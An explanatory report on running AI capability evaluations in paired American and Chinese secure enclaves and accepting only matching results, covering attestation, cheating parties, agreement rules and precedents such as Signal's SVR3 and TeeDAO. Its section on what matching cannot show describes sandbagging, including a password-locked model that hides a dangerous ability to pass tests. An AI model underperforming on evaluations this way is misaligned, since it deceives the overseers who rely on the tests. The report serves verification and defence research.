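# Running one AI evaluation on American and Chinese secure hardware and accepting only matching results

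## Secure enclaves and why rivals would want two of them

Paired-enclave evaluation is a proposed way for two states that distrust each other to agree on the result of an AI model test. Each side supplies a computer with a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. Both computers run the same test on the same model, and the states accept the result only if both computers produce it.

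Governments want to know whether advanced AI models, their rivals' as well as their own, could help someone make a pathogen, for example, or break into a power grid. But a model is effectively its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The state or company whose model is being tested (the evaluated side) therefore will not hand over the weights, and the state that wants convincing (the checking side) will not trust a score reported by its rival. An enclave would let the test run where neither side can observe or interfere with it.

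### How an enclave proves what it ran

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner and operating system. The commercial demand comes from cloud computing, where a bank or hospital rents someone else's server and doesn't want the server's owner to read its records. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of enclave designs by Li, Yang and colleagues, describes the attacker that designers usually assume. This attacker controls all the software on the machine, can start, pause or destroy the enclave at will, and in many designs can also access the hardware. Designers generally don't promise to stop the attacker from switching the machine off. Most commercial makers also exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from by-products of the processor's work, such as its timing.

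The protection and the proof work in this order:

1. The processor sets aside a region of memory for the program and blocks everything else on the machine from it. That includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones.
2. Main memory sits on separate chips, so the processor encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back. The key stays in registers that no software can read. Someone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext, although the pattern of memory accesses remains visible.
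3. Before the program starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of what it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the program changes. This hash is the measurement. A user who has a copy of the program can work out in advance what the measurement should be.
4. Each chip carries a secret key of its own, which the maker fuses into the silicon. AMD's name for it is the Chip Endorsement Key, as Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, explain.
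5. When a remote user asks for proof, the hardware (or a privileged program from the maker) writes a report and signs it with an attestation key that belongs to that chip. The report gives the measurement, the chip and the firmware version. It also repeats a random number that the user has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The signed report is the attestation.
6. A signature alone shows only that some key signed something. The user therefore needs a certificate in which the maker states that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then a certificate for the key that signed the first one, and so on up to a root signing key that the maker keeps.

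The key at the top of that chain and the fixed hardware at the bottom together form the root of trust. If either fails, no attestation that relies on them can be trusted.

The program can usually add a little data to the report before it is signed. Normally it adds a public key, which lets the user send secrets directly to the enclave over an encrypted channel. In an evaluation, it could add a hash of the test result, which would tie the score to the program that produced it.

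Even when everybody is honest, an attestation shows only which program started, and somebody still has to read the source code to find out what that program does. The measurement also has to cover everything that matters. Li and colleagues describe how SEV-ES, an earlier version of AMD's technology, did not measure the memory addresses where the startup code would load. An attacker could therefore rearrange that code, make it launch a malicious program, and still present the expected hash.

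### One program, a whole machine, or an AI chip

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached mass-market processors in 2015, put a single application in the protected region, a design called a process enclave. This keeps the amount of protected code small, but developers had to write software specially for it, and memory was limited. SGX signs its attestations in software. The application's enclave identifies itself to a "quoting enclave" from Intel, which checks the claim and signs it with a key that only it can use. That made the quoting enclave an obvious target, and according to Li and colleagues, several attacks extracted the attestation key from it.

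Since about 2019 the industry has moved towards confidential virtual machines, which protect an entire virtual computer, including its operating system. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, date AMD's version, SEV-SNP, to 2020 and Intel's, TDX, to 2021. The Chinese processor maker Hygon has a counterpart called CSV. Ordinary software runs in a confidential virtual machine without changes. This is important for AI because running a large model requires many layers of drivers and libraries that would be laborious to rewrite.

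The cost is that a whole virtual machine is much harder to measure than one application. The hardware typically measures only the first piece of startup software and relies on that to check whatever loads next. Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels that an attestation can reach:

| Level | What the attestation covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | The physical processor and its security engine |
| 2 | The platform's firmware |
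| 3 | The kernel of the operating system inside the virtual machine |
| 4 | Everything above it, including the application |

They write that today's attestations, in their most basic form, mainly cover the first two levels. An AI test program and the model it tests are both at level 4, so a report that stops at level 2 would show the checking side that a genuine chip had started in a known state, but not whether the agreed test had run. An evaluation would have to use existing techniques for extending the measurements to higher levels.

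Large models run on accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, usually several at once. These have their own memory, which the main processor's protections don't cover. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how NVIDIA's H100 joins a confidential virtual machine. The GPU has its own identity key, firmware measurement and certificate chain, which ends at NVIDIA. A startup program inside the virtual machine fetches the GPU's attestation. The two chips can then encrypt the traffic between them, and a remote user can receive both attestations in one bundle.

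The "enclave" for a large model is therefore a group of devices, and the user has to trust the maker of each. Designers other than NVIDIA have built or announced some version of the enclave feature for AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, lists Huawei, Graphcore and Google among them. Huawei matters here because a Chinese enclave for a large model would need an accelerator that China trusts.

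### Why one maker is a problem between states

A bank that rents a server can reasonably trust the chip's maker, which has no use for the bank's records and wants to protect its own reputation. Such trust seems less reasonable between states.

Suppose an American company agrees to test its model in an enclave on an American chip and send the attestation to Beijing, but the US government has secretly ordered the chip's maker to certify an extra key for officials to keep. Without running anything in an enclave, the officials can write a report that contains the correct measurement of the agreed test program and a hash of whatever score they want, sign it with the extra key, and send it to Beijing. Beijing's engineers would find that the measurement matches the one they expected and that the certificates lead back to the maker's root key. They couldn't detect the forgery from the report alone,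 because a genuine report would also contain the correct measurement and be signed with a key the maker had certified.

The case is hypothetical, but the mechanism is ordinary. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new key, can in principle produce valid attestations for any program without possessing the chip. Whether a government could lawfully compel a chipmaker to do this depends on the country's law, though a government might act without legal authority. The checking side does not need to settle the legal question, because it cannot rule out such an order and would have no way to learn of one. Washington would have the same complaint about a Chinese chip.

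Buying from several companies does not help if they all answer to one government. A machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU has two roots of trust, both American. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors headquartered in the same country is probably unacceptable for a treaty.

An alternative would be a chip that both sides could inspect closely enough to trust. Gloria Z is fairly hopeful about this in the long run, noting that commercial products already use open security chip designs such as OpenTitan. But fabrication is still opaque, so a chip may not match its published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says only that extensive design disclosure and hardware verification could "perhaps" deal with suppliers whom the checking side distrusts. Neither source identifies a chip that Washington and Beijing could both accept today.

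### The two-enclave test

The alternative is to use two enclaves, one whose root of trust lies with American makers and one whose root of trust lies with Chinese makers. Each enclave runs the same test program on the same model and questions, then returns a signed result. The result is accepted only if both attestations check out and the two answers agree. The forged report in the example above would no longer be enough, because the American government would also need a matching report from the Chinese enclave, and it has no power over the company that certifies that enclave. Each side would have to trust only the enclave from its own makers. The drawback is that the secret weights must now enter a machine built by the rival, and requiring matching results would not prevent a leak.

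This report uses one example from here on, in which an American company has a model with secret weights and China is the checking side. The test consists of 1,000 questions on a hazardous capability, such as the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The two sides have agreed in advance on a pass mark, which is the maximum number of questions the model can answer correctly and still pass. A host, which could be either side or a third party, has physical custody of the machines while the test runs.

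The questions need protection as well as the weights, because if the company saw them beforehand, it could train the model to get exactly those questions wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests how an enclave could keep both secret. The two parties send their data in encrypted form, for use by one program whose code both have read. The program can run the questions through the model while refusing any request to read individual weights, and it can limit its output to very little information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". That result carries one bit, while a list marking each of the 1,000 answers right or wrong could carry up to 1,000 bits. The list would still be tiny compared with a set of weights, but it may reveal more about what the model knows than the company would like.

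The question is timely because the two governments have begun to talk about testing. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due by November; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, back from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

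As far as public sources show, nobody has built a US-Chinese pair of enclaves for evaluating AI models. The nearest working precedent is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The pilot tested only the confidentiality part of the idea, and its participants were cooperating. A prototype by Thijsman and colleagues comes closer because it lets organisations that do not trust one another combine code and data in one confidential virtual machine. But it runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, so every participant has to trust AMD.

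Assessments of today's hardware for use between states are cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure external evaluation as "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but says existing chips may not be secure enough for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic, judging the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. An attacker could exploit such flaws without the maker's help, and a second enclave offers some protection only if the same attack does not work on both.

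## What a matching result proves, and to whom

Requiring two enclaves to agree stops some kinds of cheating and makes others easier, so a designer needs to know who might cheat, and why, before choosing any hardware. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that each government colludes with all of its domestic companies, so the American and Chinese chipmakers do whatever their own governments ask. The draft covers the broader problem of how one state could check what a rival's AI data centres are doing, but its final step is much like the two-enclave test. Each side's own computer examines the evidence, and the system releases nothing until their verdicts agree.

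### Who might cheat

In the example of the American company and the Chinese checkers, the possible cheats and their aims are these:

| Party | What it might want | How it might try |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated side (the American company and its government) | A false pass, an early look at the questions, or no result if the model is likely to fail | Submit a different model, forge the American enclave's report, or break into the Chinese enclave |
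| Checking side (the Chinese government) | The weights, a false fail, or no result if the company can't release the model without one | Forge the Chinese enclave's report, or use that enclave to copy the weights |
| American chipmaker | A false pass, on its government's orders | Certify an extra key or build in a weakness |
| Chinese chipmaker | The weights or a false fail, on its government's orders | The same methods |
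| Host | Whatever its own side wants; a neutral host might want the weights for itself | Open the machines, listen to their signals, or cut the power |

China has reason to fear a faked pass, which would lead it to believe that a dangerous model was safe. The American side's worry is a faked fail, since that could keep a harmless product off the market. Either side might also gain from blocking the test. A company that expects its model to fail would welcome the delay, and if the agreement forbids release until a model has passed, China could hold up a competitor by keeping the test from finishing.

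The evaluated side could disable the checking side's hardware much more easily than it could forge that hardware's messages. But as Cankaya points out, the checking side would notice, because the expected messages would stop arriving. To cheat undetected, the evaluated side would have to make the hardware send plausible false ones.

### What each side learns from a match

If both enclaves return "pass", China's engineers need only the Chinese result, since they trust that enclave. The matching American result adds little, because they would expect an American enclave to return "pass" regardless of the true result. At most, it reassures them that their own enclave did not suffer an accidental fault.

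The company could get a score it trusted from the American enclave, but it worried that Beijing would announce that the model had failed, and it had no way to prevent this. A match with the American score shows the company that the Chinese enclave did not misreport.

If the evaluation ran only on the Chinese enclave, China would be satisfied, but the company would have no defence against a false fail. If it ran only on the American enclave, the company would be satisfied, but China would have no defence against a false pass. The two governments need one result that both will accept, so the evaluation runs on both machines and each government can rely on its own hardware.

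The comparison also limits what the Chinese enclave can leak through its answer. If that enclave hid a fragment of the weights in its result, the result would no longer match the American one. Cankaya relies on this check, in which the evaluated side sees everything the checking side's device sends out and compares it with its own calculation. The check covers only the official output, so it does not prevent leaks through a hidden radio transmitter.

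A third state, such as Brazil, might trust neither enclave and would have an obvious reason to doubt a single report from either. If the two reports match, Brazil needs to believe only that the two governments did not collude and that neither broke into the other's machine. That is usually a reasonable belief about rivals, and it means Brazil gains more from the match than China does. But two governments that each had a dangerous model might quietly agree to pass both. Brazil could guard against this with its own enclave, and Cankaya recommends at least three computers, one of them trusted by a third party.

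### What the host can do

All this assumes that each side controls its own enclave, but whoever hosts the test has physical access to the machines. Suppose the company hosts both in Virginia. If American engineers can extract the Chinese machine's attestation key, they can forge a Chinese report to go with a forged American one. Beijing would then receive a perfect match, backed by the Chinese chipmaker's certificate even though the chipmaker had done nothing wrong.

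Moving the machines to China creates the opposite problem. Chinese engineers could open the American machine, read the weights, or forge an American report to match a false fail. The host already has influence over the maker of one enclave and physical access to the other, the combination the two-enclave test was supposed to prevent.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how hard it is to take these advantages away from a host state. A foreign government could guard its own equipment on the host's territory, as it guards an embassy. But the host would still decide which people and equipment reached the site, and it could monitor signals coming out of the site or seize it by force.

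Cankaya would have both sides guard the machines, which would sit inside the evaluated side's data centre so that its secrets never leave the premises. The draft requires physical guarding because its author doubts that an unguarded machine will soon, if ever, reliably reveal tampering by a highly capable state. That seems right, so the claim about one-sided trust is incomplete. China has to trust the guards, cameras and inspectors that kept American engineers away from the Chinese enclave, as well as the enclave itself.

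### The effect of matching, in numbers

To see how much protection the agreement rule adds, suppose that an attacker has a 0.1 probability of compromising any given enclave and that breaking one makes it no easier to break the other. The 0.1 is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probability. The last column covers an attacker who controls one of the two enclaves from the start.

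| Bad outcome | What the attacker must control | One enclave | Two enclaves that must match | Two enclaves, one already controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false verdict | Every enclave | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Leaked weights | Any enclave | 0.1 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19 | 1 |
| A blocked test | Any enclave | 0.1 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19 | 1 |

Using two enclaves instead of one makes a false verdict ten times less likely, because the attacker has to compromise both. It also nearly doubles the chance of a leak, because both enclaves hold the weights and the attacker needs to compromise only one. The chance of a blocked test rises too, because disrupting either enclave is enough. In computer security terms, requiring the results to match improves integrity but worsens confidentiality and availability.

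The 0.01 figure assumes that the two enclaves fail independently. A single flaw that let an attacker into both would push it back towards 0.1. The figure also assumes that one attacker, or two acting together, compromised both machines. If the US government had corrupted one enclave and the Chinese government the other, they would probably want opposite answers, and the results would not match.

For rival states, the last column is more realistic. If Washington can give its chipmakers secret orders, it controls the American enclave before the test begins. Its chance of getting a false pass is then 0.1, the chance of breaking the Chinese enclave. The Chinese enclave is still well worth having, because without it Washington would be certain to succeed. But a designer who quotes 0.01 to a government is assuming that the likely cheat must break both enclaves, when it already controls one.

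The same reasoning gives less assurance of secrecy. Cankaya says a party should distrust any processor it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspection. The American company should therefore assume that Beijing can read whatever enters the Chinese enclave. To steal the weights, Beijing would also need a way to send them out of the machine, and the figure of 1 in the table applies when nothing blocks that route. The company has to protect the weights by securing the room around the enclave with controlled cables, shielding and guards.

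China has a smaller version of this problem. Its secret questions must enter the American enclave, where the American government may be able to read them. A leak wouldn't change the score of a model the company had already submitted, but it could spoil the questions for testing the next one.

Either side can block the test without a break-in, by making its own enclave return a wrong answor fail to start. Harack and colleagues make the same point about a scheme in which chips run only with a licence that every party has signed, because everyone who holds a key has a veto.

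Deliberate mismatches can also leak information. A rigged Chinese enclave that had read the weights could spoil the comparison when a certain secret bit was 1 and behave normally when it was 0. Cankaya notes that each such fault can leak one bit, and suggests that the two sides agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before becoming suspicious. Nobody could copy a large model at one bit per test, but Cankaya thinks that leaking even a few bits from this part of the system could matter, because the checking side's programmable machines there handle weights, training data and customers' data.

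### Cheats who must not be caught

The probabilities above take no account of what happens to a cheat who fails. A state that has signed an agreement usually wants to go on looking as if it complies. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a covert adversary, meaning one that will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. As Cankaya summarises their idea, the threat of discovery is enough to deter cheating when

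p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of being caught, and G is what the cheat expects to gain.

If nine in ten failed attempts to cheat are detected, a penalty about 1.1 times the gain is enough to deter cheating. Repeated testing also helps, because a state that runs a 10 per cent risk of detection each time it cheats has an 88 per cent chance of being caught at least once in twenty tests. Defenders can therefore rely on imperfect checks, provided that the checks are varied and a cheat has to get past all of them every time.

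That arithmetic holds only if investigators can prove who was responsible for every attack they detect. In practice a mismatch could come from an attack, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Suppose investigators could prove responsibility in only one detected attempt out of ten. The probability of being both detected and blamed then falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and the loss from being caught has to be about 11 times the gain to deter an attack. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and also warns that if governments treat every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. How much requiring a match deters cheating therefore depends partly on what the two sides have agreed to do about a mismatch.

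Cankaya acknowledges that a state could improve its odds by rehearsing attacks in secret on copies of the equipment and using only those that proved reliable. To avoid a mismatch, the American side could also try to break into the Chinese enclave first, and falsify its own enclave's answer only if the break-in worked. If the break-in failed, both enclaves would return the unaltered score and the comparison would show nothing unusual, so guards and sensors would have to catch the attempt itself.

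The covert adversary model fits someone who falsifies verdicts better than someone who steals weights. Falsifying verdicts is useful only if it continues, so the risk of exposure grows over time, and a false verdict can be withdrawn once it is discovered. A thief needs to succeed only once and keeps the weights even if the theft is discovered later. Cankaya makes a similar distinction, accepting that small amounts of information may get past the monitors to a data centre's owner but allowing practically none to reach the state checking the data centre.

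### The dispute over one jointly trusted chip

If both states trusted the same device, they wouldn't need a pair. The "one enclave" column of the table shows how a joint device would compare. At the same 0.1 chance of compromise, it would do better than the pair on leaks and blocked tests, since the weights would enter one machine instead of two. It would do worse on false verdicts unless its builders could bring that chance down to 0.01, but it would be no worse if the attacker already controlled one enclave of the pair. The comparison matters only if somebody can build such a device, and researchers disagree about whether that is possible.

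Cankaya recommends that the field give very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips meant to be trusted by two rival states, mainly because nobody knows how to show that a chip contains no hidden weakness. Researchers have made malicious circuits by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no components and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya also cites nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a treaty could trust. Cankaya's draft says they failed at anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips, and quotes a review which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

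Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about finished AI chips. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors could dismantle a sample, but they couldn't prove that the remaining chips are identical to the ones they took apart. The alternative is for both states to supervise manufacture from the beginning, but companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, would then have to expose trade secrets that their governments regard as matters of national security.

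The proposed joint hardware would not require anyone to trust a whole AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor between each AI chip and the outside world. This "guarantee processor" would read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and could sign statements about what the chip had done. Its design would be public, and all parties would monitor its supply chain until they were satisfied. A sealed enclosure would surround both chips and erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it. One proposed use is testing a model's capabilities without revealing either side's secrets.

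They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, and then add it to existing chips. But the report also calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

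A second proposal, from Harack and colleagues, focuses on the building. Both sides would help to build, inspect and guard a data centre in a neutral country. Nothing would go in or out without the consent of both, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that could hold data. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once. They also say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre can withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

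The nuclear record is mixed. Cankaya also describes CIVET, a system that uses simple, fully inspectable hardware to analyse radiation readings from warheads. It runs jointly developed software and shows inspectors only "go" or "no-go". A joint device like this is credible because the calculation is small. Testing a large AI model takes far more computation, most of which has to run on chips that nobody can inspect. A guarantee processor could observe an AI chip's traffic, but it would have difficulty detecting a wrong answer from a sabotaged chip unless another machine repeated the work, which would again require a second enclave.

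On present evidence, Cankaya has the stronger argument about the processor that runs the model. The case for joint effort is stronger for simple components and for the building. Cankaya's plan needs both sides to trust a few parts that contain no digital logic, such as the splitters that copy light from one optical fibre into two. Harack and colleagues suggest that if nobody can make a network monitor that both sides trust, each side could install its own and compare the outputs, with a third from another country if necessary. A neutral data centre would also suit a pair of enclaves, because it would deal with the problem of the host, which a second chip cannot solve.

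### What no match can show

Matching results show how the submitted model performed, but not whether it is the model the company's customers use. If the company submits a weaker version and keeps the dangerous one for its customers, both machines will correctly report that the weaker version passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests recording a hash of the weights and code during the test and checking it again wherever the model runs. That would require enclaves in the company's ordinary data centres as well. Alternatively, the checkers could ask the public version of the model the same questions and see whether it performs similarly, but the company could then read them.

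Even the right model may score below its true ability, because developers can train a model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows a dangerous ability only when the user supplies a password known to its developer. Without the password, it would get the hazardous questions wrong on both enclaves and pass. Testers often look for hidden abilities by training a model further, but that might not help here, because the password lock may leave no trace of the ability for the training to strengthen. Petrie and colleagues call tests that resist such deception a very difficult open problem, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

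Honest developers face a milder form of the same problem. Harack and colleagues observe that users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release, so a test score is only a lower limit on its abilities. The two-enclave test uses the score as an upper limit, because a model passes by answering few enough questions correctly.

The test may also be a poor one. Both enclaves could confirm that a model had stayed below the pass mark on 1,000 written questions, even if it could still help an amateur in a laboratory in ways the questions did not cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking that a model meets a technical rule from working out whether the rule serves its purpose, which needs its own analysis. A better test might involve retraining the model or examining its internal workings, but the agreed program would then be much harder to write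 and review.

Because the questions are secret, the company can't be sure that they measure only what China has declared. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that secretly checks whether a model recognises a particular military camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in the other side's defences. Matching results wouldn't protect against this, since both enclaves would run the disguised test correctly. Limiting the output to a single pass or fail would help, because a few planted questions could hardly affect it. Harack and colleagues also suggest public programs for checking secret tests, and inspection by people from neutral states.

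Finally, a match covers only the model submitted for testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the wider task into checking a state's declared computing and establishing that it has no significant undeclared computing. Paired enclaves can help only with the first part. A government could submit a harmless model for testing and train a dangerous one in a hidden data centre. Intelligence agencies might notice a far more capable model once it was in wide economic or military use, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one used only for AI research or cyber operations might be harder to detect.

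## Choosing the agreement rule: what blockchain and messaging systems do

Requiring two enclaves to return the same result is one possible agreement rule. Messaging services and blockchain projects have tried several others because they also depend on hardware that someone may eventually break. None was designed for rival states, and none tests AI models, but their records show what happens under each rule when one maker's enclave fails.

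### What each rule protects

The most lenient rule accepts a result from any one enclave, and the strictest requires every enclave to return the same result. A designer with n enclaves can also choose a rule in between, requiring at least k of them to agree. A designer who cares most about secrecy can also split the secret into shares, so that no enclave holds all of it.

Suppose each enclave comes from a different maker. This table gives the number of makers that would have to be corrupt, and cooperating, to do each kind of harm:

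| Rule | To forge a result | To read the secret | To block the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of n is enough | 1 | 1 | n |
| All n must agree | n | 1 | 1 |
| k of n must agree | k | 1 | n − k + 1 |
| Any k shares rebuild the secret | Depends on how the enclaves compute with the shares | k | n − k + 1 |

When k of n makers must agree, the number of makers needed to forge a result and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1. Raising k by one therefore means that forging takes one more maker and blocking takes one fewer. To make both harder, the designer has to add makers. No voting rule improves secrecy, because every enclave runs the whole job and so needs the whole secret.

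The earlier illustrative figure, a 0.1 chance of compromising any given enclave independently of the others, gives these probabilities:

| Rule | False verdict | Blocked test | False verdict, one enclave already controlled | Blocked test, one enclave already controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two of two | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

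If the attacker is a government that already controls one enclave, adding a third and accepting any two matching results makes a blocked test much less likely than requiring both of two enclaves to agree. But it nearly doubles the chance of a false verdict, because the attacker can choose which of the other two enclaves to break. It also puts a third copy of the weights at risk. A neutral tie-breaker may still be worth having, mainly for availability.

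### Signal's split secret

Signal, an encrypted messaging service, split the secret it stores for key recovery. Its servers can't read users' messages, so someone who loses a phone also loses the key to the message history unless a copy exists elsewhere. A short PIN can keep that copy private, even from Signal, but only if there is a limit on guesses that Signal's staff can't lift. An enclave can enforce that limit. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains that other companies' recovery systems each rely on one type of secure hardware, so an attacker who broke it could recover many users' keys.

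Their system, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), uses three groups of servers. One group runs Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, one runs AMD SEV-SNP enclaves in Google's, and one runs Amazon's Nitro enclaves in Amazon's. Backup and recovery work as follows:

1. When a user makes a backup, each group creates a new key for that user and keeps it inside its enclaves.
2. To recover the secret, the user's phone first checks each group's attestation. It then sends each group the PIN in a disguised form.
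3. Each group combines the disguised PIN with its key and returns an answer that only the phone can interpret. The group learns neither the PIN nor whether it was correct.
4. The phone uses the three answers together to rebuild the secret.
5. Each group counts the requests it has answered and deletes the user's key after u of them, a limit that the phone sets when it makes the backup.

If any t + 1 of n groups can rebuild the secret, and every group enforces a limit of u guesses, a guesser gets at most nu/(t + 1) attempts, rounded down. Signal chose n = 3 and t = 2, so all three groups are needed and a guesser gets u attempts. If any two groups had been enough, a guesser could have used different pairs for different guesses and made about 1.5u attempts.

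An attacker who controls the Intel and AMD enclaves, and the clouds they run in, still has to query an Amazon enclave for every guess. An attacker who controls all three types still has to guess each user's PIN, but can make unlimited guesses. The drawback of this design is that losing one group stops every recovery. Signal accepts this risk, and writes in the notes to its published code that it will "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". It can do so because phones normally keep their own copy of the secret and can make a fresh backup. Only people who had lost their phones in the meantime would be harmed.

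Each group is itself a cluster, with seven servers in production. Clustering guards against an attacker with physical access who resets a server's count of guesses by restoring its memory to an earlier state. Signal modified the protocol that keeps the servers' records consistent, and the count survives even if an attacker does this to two servers in a cluster at once.

Signal chose three makers because it judged that nobody was likely to break all of them simultaneously, which Connell and colleagues define as within the time it takes to discover a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. In October 2025, Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reported that two new attacks, Battering RAM and Wiretap, had used hardware fitted to the machine to break SGX and SEV-SNP, two of SVR3's three enclave types. An attacker would have needed physical access in both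 Microsoft's and Google's data centres. The Amazon share would still have protected the secrets, but Signal's margin had shrunk from two spare makers to none.

By mid-2024, Signal had deployed part of SVR3 to millions of users, at a cost of a quarter of a cent per user per year. In January 2025, Signal removed a field for SVR3 credentials from its server code and described the field as deprecated, so it may have since withdrawn the system.

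Signal can also change the rule, because it writes the phone app that decides which enclave programs to accept and how to combine their answers. Connell and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust the released app, though outsiders can inspect its source code. The three hardware makers are all American, so SVR3 offers no protection if the US government can command all of them.

### A committee with Chinese hardware

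*Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TeeDAO, that comes closer to a US-Chinese pair. It ran on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and China's Hygon CSV together. TeeDAO stores secrets and computes with them for months or years, so an attacker might break one type of enclave and later another, collecting shares of the secrets from each.

TeeDAO's enclaves form a committee of n = 3t + 1 members, where t is the largest number that may be corrupt at once. The smallest useful committee has four members and tolerates one corrupt member. Since t members might refuse to answer, the committee must be able to act on the votes of the remaining 2t + 1. Any two groups of 2t + 1 members overlap by at least

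(2t + 1) + (2t + 1) − (3t + 1) = t + 1

members. At least one member of the overlap is honest and won't vote for two contradictory decisions, so the committee can never approve both.

Each secret is split using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. When t = 1, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member holds one point on the line. If the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, the four members hold the values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point reveals nothing about it because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Larger committees use curves that take t + 1 points to determine.

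To refresh the shares, the members jointly generate a random line that crosses the y-axis at zero, such as y = −5x, and add its values to the shares they hold. The line encoding the secret becomes y = 7 − 2x and the shares become 5, 3, 1 and −1. The secret is still 7, and no member has to reassemble it during the refresh. An attacker who stole the first member's 10 before the refresh and the second member's 3 after it would draw a line through the two points and get 17 instead of 7.

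Refreshing works only if the attacker never holds more than t current shares, so the committee also has to evict broken hardware. Chipmakers publish signed lists of versions with known flaws. A member that finds a newer list can submit it as evidence, and the current leader then proposes removing the affected enclaves. The other members each check the chipmaker's signature and vote. If they approve, the remaining members create new shares of the secrets, which makes the evicted enclaves' shares useless. A repaired enclave can apply to return and receives a new share. The committee can also suspend an enclave that has not proved its status recently enough, and expel one that has signed contradictory messages.

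Between rival states, the weak point is relying on the chipmaker's list. Xu and colleagues assume that flaws eventually become known through the makers' own channels, but a maker that had built in a weakness on its government's orders would have no reason to publish it. The committee would then go on trusting the hardware.

The best-known performance figures come from committees that ran entirely on Intel TDX. With 61 members, TeeDAO stored secrets at up to 1.8 times the rate of COBRA, an earlier system for keeping shared secrets, which the researchers ran on a server without enclaves. That was about a fifth of the rate of HotStuff, the voting protocol underlying TeeDAO, which keeps nothing secret. In committees of four and seven, TeeDAO added less than 18 per cent to the time needed for joint computation on the shares, in tasks that included encryption, finding routes through a network,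 regression and a neural-network benchmark. Even without TeeDAO, computing on shares is far slower than ordinary computation.

Xu and colleagues tested mixed hardware only in committees of four and seven. The mixed committee of four stored 25,100 secrets a second, compared with 36,100 for TDX alone and 20,200 for SGX alone. The mixed committee of seven took about 5.5 seconds to remove a member and redistribute its secrets. All the machines were on a fast local network, with round trips under a tenth of a millisecond. A committee with members in Virginia and Beijing would spend much more of its time waiting for messages.

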